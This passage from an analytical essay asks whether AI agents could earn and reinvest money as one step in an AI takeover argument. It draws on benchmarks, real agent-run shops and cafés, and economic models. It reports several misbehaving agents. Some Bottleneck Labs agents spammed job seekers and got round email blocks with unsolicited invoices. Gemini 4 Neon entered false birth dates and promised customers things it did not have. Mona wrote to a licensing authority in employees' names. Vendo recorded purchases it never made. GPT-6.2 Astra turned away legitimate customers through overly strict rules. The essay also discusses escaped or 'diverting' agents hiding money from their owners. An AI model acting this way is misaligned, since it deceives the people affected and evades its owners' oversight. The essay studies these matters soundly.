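However, Hong and colleagues had already removed one task from their test because it was too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step, so it still needs its designers but doesn't need a person for every chart. Premise 1 requires only success at individual tasks like this one, so evidence that AI can't replace an employee does little to weaken it.

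Real freelancing is still less self-contained than the RLI. Clients leave things out of briefs and change their minds. Someone also has to find the clients, a problem that is much clearer when agents run their own businesses. But a real client might point out the ring's clumsy prongs and ask for another version, which the test doesn't allow. A client paying $20 instead of $200 might also accept a ring that an RLI evaluator would reject.

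### A seller can choose its work

How strongly a 16% success rate counts against premise 1 depends on how the successes are spread across projects. An agent with a 16% chance of success at any project it takes on would fail about five clients out of six, and would soon have too bad a reputation to stay in business. But an agent that nearly always succeeds at 16% of projects and fails at the rest would have the same average, and it could specialise and do well.

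The evidence suggests the second but doesn't settle it. When the RLI launched, the agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, image-making, report writing, data collection and coding interactive charts. Manus, for example, made acceptable Halloween advertisements for a client's recipes. By July the agents could do some kinds of work in minutes and still could not do others at all. Because agents judge their own work poorly, it would be hard to tell beforehand which kinds they could do, but an owner could see which jobs clients sent back and stop offering those. Premise 2 considers whether the fees would cover the cost of the failed jobs.

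Software is the most likely thing for an agent to sell. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that AIs have completed week-long programming tasks in MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test. The agent must write its own version of an existing program from scratch, but it can run the original. Comparing the two programs' outputs gives it a reliable way to find its mistakes, which it lacked with the ring. An agent could work under much the same conditions if a business hired it to rewrite an old stock-control program in a modern language. The RLI provides little evidence about this kind of work because it excludes desktop and mobile applications.

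Agents still do other software work badly. OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex inference coding, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it has the best overall score on the paper's test. An agent would do best to look for programming jobs with a clear specification and a quick way to test the result. There are plenty of these jobs, enough to make premise 1 true for a limited but valuable range of work.

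An AI that can do the work may still find no one to pay for it, because clients can use the same models themselves. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance websites, reports that job postings on Upwork fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation in 2025. Early in 2026, Upwork said that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Many clients who used to pay for a translated document or a few product descriptions now get them from a chatbot.

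Larger projects look more promising, but an agent may struggle to win them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have bigger budgets and involve more hours. Nearly half of the AI-related computing projects on Upwork ask for expert-level experience, according to 虎嗅网, and an agent with a new account would have no past clients to vouch for it.

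## What happened when AI agents were told to make a profit

Translating contracts well is only one part of running a translation business. Someone also has to find clients, set prices, keep spending below income and remember what the agent promised a week earlier. The Remote Labor Index tests none of this because it gives the agent a finished brief.

Since 2025, several companies have given agents real or simulated money and told them to make a profit. These experiments test premises 1 and 2 together, since a business has to find paying customers and spend less than they pay. Most come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses. All the agents were owned agents, working with money provided by a company or a person.

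### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. A run took about 2,000 interactions and up to ten hours. The agents sometimes did better than people, but The Decoder reports that they also spiralled into conspiracy theories at times. Andon Labs concluded that models lacked long-term coherence, meaning they couldn't keep acting sensibly on one plan through a long task.

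Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, which lasts a simulated year and is harder. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email and moves the stock from storage into the machine. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries come late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. An agent that misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business five times and its score is the average.

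In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the best score, finishing the year with $15,515 on average. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the best models kept working at a steady rate all year and got good prices by bargaining hard or finding a better supplier.

The leading models can now control costs and stay organised for a simulated year, which earlier ones often couldn't. They write between 60 and 100 million tokens per run. Epoch AI counts 240,000 tokens as a person's working day, so the models do the equivalent of at least 250 working days of thinking to make a profit of about $15,000.

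The agent also doesn't have to find customers, which is one of the four jobs. The simulation calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

### The machine in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same business with a real machine, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic chose a small office shop because it is simple. If an AI couldn't run one, companies would have little reason to let it manage anything larger.

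*KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer), a German article about a later Andon Labs shop, reports that the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office traded poorly at first and that the model running it had an identity crisis. Lukas Petersson, the co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, said in an interview that within six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). After a year, he doubted that people could do much better.

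That makes the office machine the most promising of the real businesses. But Petersson runs the company that built the agent, and the article gives no sales, costs or profits to support his claim. The machine also had an unusually easy market, since its customers worked in the building and many were presumably curious about it.

A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom had less friendly customers. In what Il Sole 24 Ore calls a sort of socialist revolution, journalists persuaded the agent, Claudius, to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5, losses that no skill at buying stock would make up for.

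A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, was harder to fool. About 25 of *Fortune*'s editors and reporters asked it to buy things for a conference and did their best to make it fail. One had Claude write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead, naming senior staff, to make a request look official, but Vendo turned it down. However, Vendo couldn't keep up with the number of orders. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

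A company could avoid this by giving each client a separate copy of the agent. That would suit bookkeeping or translation, where one client's work rarely affects another's. It would help less in a shop, where all the copies would share the same money and stock.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, board games, candles, clothing and snacks. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that within two weeks Luna had also made mistakes with the staff's schedules and placed large orders for things the shop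 didn't need. Luna forecast a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, more than four months after the opening, Schäfer reported that the shop was still losing money, though the staff were happy.

There are better figures for the Andon Café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Baristas make the coffee, and an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything else. AP (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Some of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

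Mona did much of that setup well. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It was worse at running the café day to day, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees.

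Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of this, which adds that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona tried to replace them with 22.5 kg of canned ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the Hall of Shame.

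Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Once an order falls outside the window, it is no longer part of the input Mona works from. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes one case in which Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery. This problem looks fairly easy to fix, since software could show the agent a list of recent orders before it places another. Vending-Bench 2 already gives its agents tools for notes and reminders.

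But better stock control wouldn't have saved the café, because it sold too little to cover a barista's wages. It still made no profit in November, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager might have failed there too, but Andon Labs didn't open a second café with a human manager for comparison.

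The shop and the café are weak evidence about whether an agent could make money from white-collar work, because neither sells it. Both also pay rent, wages and suppliers, while an agent that kept accounts for small firms would need little besides a computer and tokens. Mona's token bill is more relevant, because an accounting agent with too few clients would also have trouble covering its token bill.

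### Selling to strangers by email

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' August 2026 experiment had no rent to pay and could sell whatever they liked. Each had a bank account, an email address, a Mac and an account with Stripe, which processes online payments. Several chose to sell white-collar services. They earned nothing, partly because of how they looked for customers.

The agent running Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite people's CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News, a forum where programmers post that they are looking for work, and emailed them repeatedly. One job seeker complained on the forum of getting about three emails a day. The agent running Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of software code. When its email services blocked it for sending too much, it began advertising through Stripe invoices, which Stripe emails to the customer. It sent 50 invoices to strangers. Grok's agent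 did the same on a smaller scale, billing $81 in all.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better but was no more successful. It offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours and wrote to 20 prospective customers, but none replied. Another agent, Muse, was idle for more than 40 hours at a stretch.

The seven businesses together sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, too few to judge whether the services were any good or the prices too high. The agents spent only about $360 of the $2,100 they had, and their paid advertisements appeared 76 times.

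Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public diary of a smaller experiment, in which an agent called Tally has $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000. A human opened the accounts and handed over a prepaid card. Tally's rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be a person. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and would have to sell 257 copies to reach the target. It ended its second day with 24 visitors and no sales, which is too early to mean much. That day it also came across another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and whose website still listed its revenue as $0.

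### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The best test so far of an agent's ability to start a business is MMM-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. The initials stand for Make Me a Million. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, three of the leading models, each started five businesses of their own devising. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could create further agents to help it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the rules:

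- no cold outreach, meaning that the agents couldn't write to people who hadn't contacted them
- easy refunds
- delivery within 24 hours
- nothing that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot
- no human help

The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. The losses in the table come from the accounts in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and each model's spending is its revenue plus its loss.

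| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. Its advertising cost an average of just $65 for each business. It asked for a human's help 21 times, partly because it wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every model in the test, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model would do best in business.

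People did buy from Fable, whose two main products were energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, and funeral programmes printed the same day. The funeral programmes brought in $338 from two sales, more than any other business in the test, but also made the largest loss, $503, because Fable spent about $420 to win each customer and received $169 from each.

The permit report business came much closer to breaking even. Four builders paid a total of $316, and the business lost $134, so it recovered about 70% of what it spent, more than any of the others. It was also one of the clearest examples of white-collar work in the test, with no goods to buy and no shop to rent. A translation service, also Fable's, made one sale and lost $104.

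All 12 of the test's sales came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. If Fable had reached 4% with the same number of clicks and the same average price, its revenue would have been about $1,640, almost enough to cover the $1,711 it spent. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, and because four sales of one product are too few to establish a rate for it. But it suggests that Fable's advertising was a third to a half as effective as a competent person's, and better models could plausibly close that gap.

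The spending leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. The agents worked for more than three days and could create more agents, so this cost may well have exceeded their revenue of $826. Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. That seems fair for Fable's permit reports if the tokens were cheap, but it is too optimistic about the other 14 businesses.

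### How much the rules held the agents back

A person who opened a translation agency wouldn't expect to recover the cost of advertising within seventy-seven hours. A seller learns from early spending which advertisements work, and satisfied clients come back without another advertisement, so the same business could lose money in its first week and make money by its tenth. More time doesn't always help, as the café shows, but the café had to pay rent and wages throughout.

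The delivery rule probably also mattered. It pushed the agents towards small, quick products, whereas evidence from the freelance market suggests that larger projects are better business for an AI. It also left clients little time to ask for changes.

The ban on cold outreach removed a common way to find clients, since many consultants get their first job by writing to a stranger. It is hard to say how much the ban reduced earnings. The Bottleneck Labs agents had no such rule, and their thousands of emails drew complaints but brought in no money. However, those emails were sent in bulk, and an agent that studied ten firms carefully and wrote a good letter to each might have done better.

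Some models lost income because of their scruples. Besides Astra's refusal to accept terms of service, Fable wouldn't enter an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon entered one twice, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Its looser standards also let it complete tasks that the other models passed to a human. The test should have favoured a dishonest agent, because 77 hours leaves little time for broken promises to harm a seller, but Neon still lost the most money.

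The agents in the takeover argument might have fewer scruples than Fable. They could open accounts more quickly, accept any terms and pretend to be human. This is plausible, since Mona once wrote to the alcohol licensing authorities in the names of Andon Labs employees. Lying about who is selling could remove some obstacles for an agent that does honest work, but it wouldn't make more people want the work.

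### Simulated profits, real losses

In a simulated vending business, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, opened five real businesses and sold nothing. Some of the difference is due to time, since the simulation lasts a year and the real businesses had less. Some is due to caution, since agents in the simulation don't have to accept terms of service.

Access to customers probably explains more. The agents did best in Vending-Bench 2 and at Anthropic's office, where customers came without the agents having to find them. The café had fewer than ten sales on a typical day, Fable converted less than half as many clicks as a human-run business, and seven agents on the open internet attracted a total of 11 visitors. Petersson thinks the simplicity of the operation explains how well AI performs. He thinks AI can already run a vending company, and that something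 like Walmart is two years away and health care is five. Simplicity clearly helps, but a website that offers to repair web pages is simpler than a café, and it had no customers.

Of the cases here, the office machine also came closest to sustaining a profit with little human help, but the evidence is its builder's word. Truth Terminal made far more money, but from gifts of cryptocurrency. Settling whether an agent can support itself would require the accounts of a business that had run for at least several months, with the model's tokens and all the human help counted as costs.

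An agent has a much easier start at an established firm. A bookkeeping company, for example, already has a price list and clients who trust it, so its agents only have to do the accounts. The failures in these experiments are therefore a much greater obstacle for an independent agent, which has to find its own customers, than for an owned or diverting one.

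## Whether the earnings would exceed the costs

To satisfy premise 2, an agent has to bring in more than it costs to run, even if it does the accounts at an established bookkeeping firm and doesn't have to find its own clients. Premise 4, that the sum can grow large, is harder to satisfy because the profit has to last while the number of agents selling the same work grows enormously.

### The break-even condition

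Qu and colleagues write the requirement as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected revenue, the average over good and bad weeks. C_op is the cost of operating the agent over the same period. Its five terms cover, in order, model time (inference), outside software such as a tax database, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts.

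The list omits the cost of finding customers, which can be the largest, as it was for Fable 5.2's funeral programmes. It also omits human help, so an agent could count as meeting the condition even if an unpaid employee checked all its work.

An AI can make a profit on very little revenue if its costs are even lower. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The agent made a profit if each post cost less than that to write and publish, but they don't report its costs.

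They also point out that few tests measure revenue and costs together. In *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), a typical case, nine models earned between about $240 and $2,700 in a simulated year of freelancing. The simulated costs are those of a person, such as living expenses and rest, rather than the cost of an agent's tokens.

### An average freelance project

The total value of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects works out at $600 each, a little less than the average that Mazeika and colleagues report. Suppose an agent attempts every project, and clients pay in full for work they accept and nothing for the rest. Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, so it would earn an average of about $95 per attempt (0.158 × $600). If it always spent the full $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed for each project, it would lose about $55 per attempt.

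The last column of the table shows the success rate at which an agent that always spent the maximum would break even (the spending cap divided by $600).

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending cap | Success rate needed at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | 25% |

If each model spent up to its cap, the best one, Fable 5, would be the furthest from breaking even. It succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.8, but its tokens cost more, so the Center for AI Safety tripled its spending cap. However, the Center set the caps high enough that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $95 per project, and it may well have spent less.

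The calculation also assumes that the projects an agent can do are worth as much as the ones it can't. This was false in 2025, when the six projects that Manus completed were worth an average of $287. If Fable 5's successes had been equally cheap, it would have earned only $45 per attempt. By July 2026 the agents did at least as well on long projects as on short ones, so this is probably less of a problem now. But half the projects cost $200 or less, and at a 15.8% success rate a $200 project brings in an average of only $32 per attempt, so an agent would do better to skip most of those projects.

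### Choosing jobs and winning them

An agent that could predict which projects it would get right would earn $600 and spend at most $150 on each one it accepted. It could cover its costs with much less accurate predictions. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects and failed on 202. If it had turned down half of the failures and kept all the successes, its success rate would have been 27%, just over the 25% it needs to break even when it spends the full $150 on every project.

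Agents judge their own work too poorly to make this choice reliably, so an owner would probably have to make it, learning from the jobs that clients send back. The agent would lose money while the owner learned, as most new businesses do at first.

The agent also spends money to win jobs, because it uses tokens to read each advertisement and write a proposal, and most bids fail. If a bid costs $2 and one in twenty succeeds, winning a job costs $40 on average. The agent may also have to charge less than its rivals.

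Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or train to improve a skill, and clients chose between bids based on price and reputation. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, and the average winning bid fell to 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. The model with the largest market share, GPT-OSS-120B, won its jobs at an average of 55% of the budget.

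An agent that bids 61% of the budget on a $600 project would be paid $366, so if each attempt costs $150, it would need to succeed 41% of the time to break even. At 71%, it would need to succeed 35% of the time. The 61% and 71% figures are only a rough guide to what real agents would bid. The simulated agents paid nothing for compute, so they could never lose money by bidding too low, and an agent that pays for tokens would have to stop lowering its bids sooner. On the other hand, the clients gave more weight to reputation than to price, and agents bid considerably less in markets where price mattered most than in markets where it mattered little.

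### Falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same were true of freelance projects, Fable 5's cost per attempt would fall from $150 to about $12 within a year. It could then make a profit by attempting every project, even if it failed at 84% of them and accepted 61% of the client's budget, since it would earn an average of $58 per attempt.

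Costs may fall more slowly in practice. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of ability, and people tend to spend the savings on a better model or on letting the agent work for longer. Qu and colleagues note that agent programs such as OpenClaw use very large numbers of tokens, but they also cite MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, 24 hours of work on a project, the most the July tests allowed, would cost $24. An agent would need to succeed on only 4% of $600 projects to cover that, though nobody has shown that M2.5 can.

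Lower costs make it very likely that some agents will satisfy premise 2, if they don't already. As Qu and colleagues argue, an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time, to support itself. One that earns a good margin on converting old spreadsheets doesn't need to take ring design jobs. But every other seller's costs fall too, so the 13-fold saving may go to clients through lower prices.

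### Growth from reinvested profit

Premise 4 depends on how quickly profit can pay for more agents. A simple model gives the growth rate as:

g = (R − C) / F

R is one agent's revenue for a year, and C is its running costs for that year. F is the upfront cost of adding one more agent, which might include setting up its accounts, advertising for its first clients and buying tokens until those clients pay.

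Take some invented figures, and suppose that R is $20,000, C is $15,000 and F is $5,000. Each agent makes a profit of $5,000 a year, enough to add another, so g is 1, or 100% a year. If the agents reinvest their profit as it arrives, their number after t years is the starting number multiplied by e^(gt). Growing from 100 agents to a million is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 years. If they reinvest only at the end of each year, their number doubles annually and the same growth takes about 13 years.

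The result is very sensitive to the profit margin. If revenue falls by a fifth, to $16,000, profit falls by four-fifths and the nine years become 46. If running costs fall 13-fold while revenue stays at $20,000, the nine years become about two and a half. Karnofsky's scenario, in which copies earn money and quickly multiply into the billions, needs something like the second case, where costs fall much more than prices.

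### More agents, lower prices

Prices would be unlikely to hold, because to sell more of something a seller usually has to charge less. Economists measure the effect by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is 1.5 at every price, then

new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^−1.5

The agents in the example keep $5,000 of every $20,000 they earn, so a 25% fall in price would eliminate their profit. The price would fall that far once total supply had grown by 54% (0.75^−1.5 ≈ 1.54).

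If the 100 agents begin with 1% of the market and the other sellers carry on as before, the agents can grow to about 5,500 before they stop making money. If the falling price drives every other seller out, the agents can grow to 15,400, which is still far below a million.

The agents could expand into other kinds of work more easily than a person with one trade could. A million agents each earning $20,000 a year would need $20 billion a year from clients. Upwork cites an estimate, from a study it commissioned, that contingent digital knowledge work (skilled computer work by freelancers and other temporary staff) will be a $1.3 trillion market in 2028. The agents would need about 1.5% of that, so they would hardly affect prices if they spread evenly across the market.

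However, independent agents would compete with companies' agents, which could soon work as many hours as hundreds of millions of employees if Li and Bye are right. Those companies would determine the price, and a group of independent agents would have to accept it, even if the group had added almost nothing to the supply.

An elasticity of 1.5 may also be too generous. It implies that clients spend more in total as prices fall, because they find new uses for cheap work. Upwork's business shows little sign of that so far. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expected faster automation. Changes to Google's search results were also bringing it fewer clients. Clients who do the work with a chatbot may be getting more of it done without paying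 a freelancer, but an agent that needs to be hired can't earn money from them.

### Why copyable workers earn little

Several economists have argued that the price of AI work would stop falling near the cost of compute. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson made this argument about emulated workers, which are software copies of particular human brains. Hanson argued that if anyone can copy a willing worker, employers will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, and the extra copies will push the wage down almost to that cost.

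*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to human wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages may rise forever if there are always harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before machines reach that limit, if automation makes labour abundant faster than the economy builds the equipment for it to work with.

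Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages end up. He assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Suppose it takes α units of compute to do what a worker does, and each unit adds A dollars to the economy's output. Hiring the worker saves α units, which someone can use elsewhere, so the worker is worth

wage = A × α

and no employer has a reason to pay more. (For a worker who can do several tasks, α is for the one that needs the most compute.) If renting enough chip time to replace a bookkeeper for a year costs $15,000, a human bookkeeper who asks for $20,000 will lose the job to a machine.

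The same limit applies to an agent's fees. A client who can rent the chips and run the same model for $15,000 has little reason to pay an agent $20,000. The agent's revenue then roughly equals its costs, so g is close to zero and the agent can support itself but can't multiply. This is compatible with premise 2, which only requires the agent to cover its costs, but it is a serious problem for premise 4.

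The model describes the long run under perfect competition. Small businesses often pay an accountant for work they could do themselves with the right software, because they don't want to learn the software or take responsibility for mistakes. An AI agent could keep some profit margin for the same reason, though another agent could offer the same convenience for slightly less.

In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the economy will reach that point soon. They argue that AI still costs far more than people for many tasks. Where that is true, people keep the work and agents earn nothing from it. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as checking products by eye. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The warning was reasonable in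 2025, but it probably applies less to office work done by language models, because a 13-fold yearly fall in cost is much faster than halving.

### Who gets the money instead

In Restrepo's model the economy still grows, and most of the income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero, but as a group they are no poorer than before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Clients also gain because they get the work more cheaply.

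Whether the agents rent or own their chips therefore matters to the takeover argument. If chips are scarce, their owners can charge as much as the work is worth, and an agent that rents will lose its profit to them. An agent that owned chips would keep that income and could spend it on more chips. It would then be growing as an investor, at the rate of return on chips, and its skill at bookkeeping would make little difference. A company that runs its own models in its own data centres is already in this position, even if it reports a loss because of heavy spending.

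Other scarce things would gain value too. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes how, for most of history, land was scarce and people were easy to replace, until the Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor. AI may reverse that by making labour reproducible. Korinek and Suh add that bottlenecks in other scarce inputs could make the fall in wages worse. Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals, which more compute may not be able to replace. Sites with permission for a data centre and a connection to the power grid are probably another example.

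### Price competition on Upwork

Upwork gives some early evidence about the theory because freelancers there already compete for work that AI has made easier. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win each quarter, using four kinds of information: the freelancer's self-description, education and past jobs, reviews, and hourly rate. They then compared how much each kind contributed to the prediction in fields where AI can do a lot of the work and fields where it can do little, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

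In translation, the most exposed field, the first three together became 7.8% less important relative to an unexposed field, and the hourly rate became 1.1% more important. Part of the 7.8% drop follows from the calculation, because the contributions have to add up to the predicted demand, and demand in the exposed fields had fallen by about 7%. The hourly rate's rise in importance is more informative because it went against that decline.

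Siddiq and Zhang also checked whether clients were moving to cheaper freelancers or treating a high price as a sign of quality. In the last four quarters, expensive freelancers' advantage in contracts over cheap ones shrank by 7.9% more in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the difference was only 3.2%, which could have been chance. The shift is recent and fairly small, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

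The study recorded each freelancer's hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so it can't show whether rates fell. It also covers only human freelancers, who have rent to pay and so can't cut their prices as far as AI agents can.

Now that clients care less about degrees and reviews, an agent with a new account and neither of these should find it easier to get hired. But a client who chooses mainly on price will also drop the agent as soon as a cheaper one appears.

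*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that clients paid for more work on AI-related jobs but hardly any more per hour. The report covers postings that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving something an AI made. The fixed budgets in these postings were about 52% higher than in others from the same month and line of work. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

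Bigger projects would still help an agent a little. An agent that spends $40 on bids to win a job recovers the money more easily from a $900 project than from a $600 one. But its token bill grows with the size of the job, so most of the extra budget would pay for the extra work.

In the same report, the kinds of work that people often use ChatGPT for tended to lose postings relative to the rest of the website. Postings for content writing, which made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the report's sample, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation, which few people use ChatGPT for, gained about a third relative to the rest of the website. But 20 of the 63 kinds of work didn't fit this pattern, including six that gained ground despite heavy ChatGPT use. Chin and colleagues warn that their data can't establish that ChatGPT replaced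 the freelancers.

Based on the Upwork evidence and the simulated market, margins are likely to be low wherever many sellers have access to the same models. This evidence is much less informative about sellers who have something the others lack.

### A better model than anyone else's

The theory assumes that every seller can run an equally good AI. If one developer has a much better model and doesn't release it, clients can only turn to a human professional or a weaker AI instead, so the price can stay well above the cost of compute.

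Restrepo describes a premium of this kind for workers whose skill is the only way to get an essential task done. They can charge for that scarcity until AI learns the last of their tasks, when their wages drop suddenly. The first AI able to do the task could collect much of that premium in the meantime. For example, in July 2026 a business with the only access to Fable 5 could have completed about 18 more of the Remote Labor Index's projects than a rival using Opus 4.8, and could have charged nearly as much for those projects as a person would.

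The advantage lasts only until another company catches up or the developer puts the model on sale. Until then, it could be worth a great deal, since copies of the model could work for thousands of clients at once. But an independent agent would find it hard to get this advantage, because it would have to be an escaped copy of the unreleased model or improve itself faster than the leading companies improve their models. If it ran a model that anyone can download, it would have no such advantage. A diverting agent inside the developer could get the advantage more easily, because it already works with the best model there is.

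A good reputation can also raise an agent's earnings. In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, the sellers with the best reputations took far more than their share because agents could do many jobs at once, especially when all the jobs were alike. With more varied jobs, more agents found work that suited them. A single trusted agent might therefore earn well in a market where its many imitators earn nothing. However, Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest that reputation is losing some of its value in the fields where agents are strongest.

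### Inventions and trading

An agent that sells its time gets paid once for each job, but one that invented a cheaper way to make batteries could sell the idea to every manufacturer, for a price that depended on what it saved them. A patent or secrecy would keep others from copying it for a while. However, copies of one model may well think of the same inventions, so a million copies wouldn't produce a million times as many as one. If rival AIs are doing research too, the valuable ideas go to whoever finds them first, which will often be the company with the most compute.

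Qu and colleagues think an agent might also support itself by trading, which needs no clients. Trading is probably the quickest way for a very capable AI with some capital to become rich.

Trading profits don't grow in proportion to the money invested, though, because buying a share pushes up its price. Suppose an AI notices that a share is 1% too cheap, and that each million dollars it spends raises the average price it pays by 0.1%. If it spends x million dollars, its profit in millions is:

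x × (1% − 0.1% × x)

With $1 million, the AI makes $9,000. With $5 million it makes $25,000, the most it can get from this opportunity, and with $10 million it makes nothing. More copies don't help, since they would all notice the same underpriced share. If they traded separately, each would keep buying while it could still gain, and together they would use up the whole profit.

A trading AI can get around this only by finding more opportunities, in more markets, than its competitors do. That could still make it very wealthy, because financial markets are enormous and some of their prices are wrong. But its earnings would depend on how many mistakes other traders made, and those traders would make fewer as they began using equally good AIs.

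## Getting paid: platforms, banks and digital currency

Premise 3 of the takeover argument is that AIs can receive and keep the money they earn. Owned agents have no trouble with this, because clients pay the owner. An independent agent has no owner to collect its fees, and a diverting agent needs somewhere to keep money without its owner knowing.

### From the client to the bank

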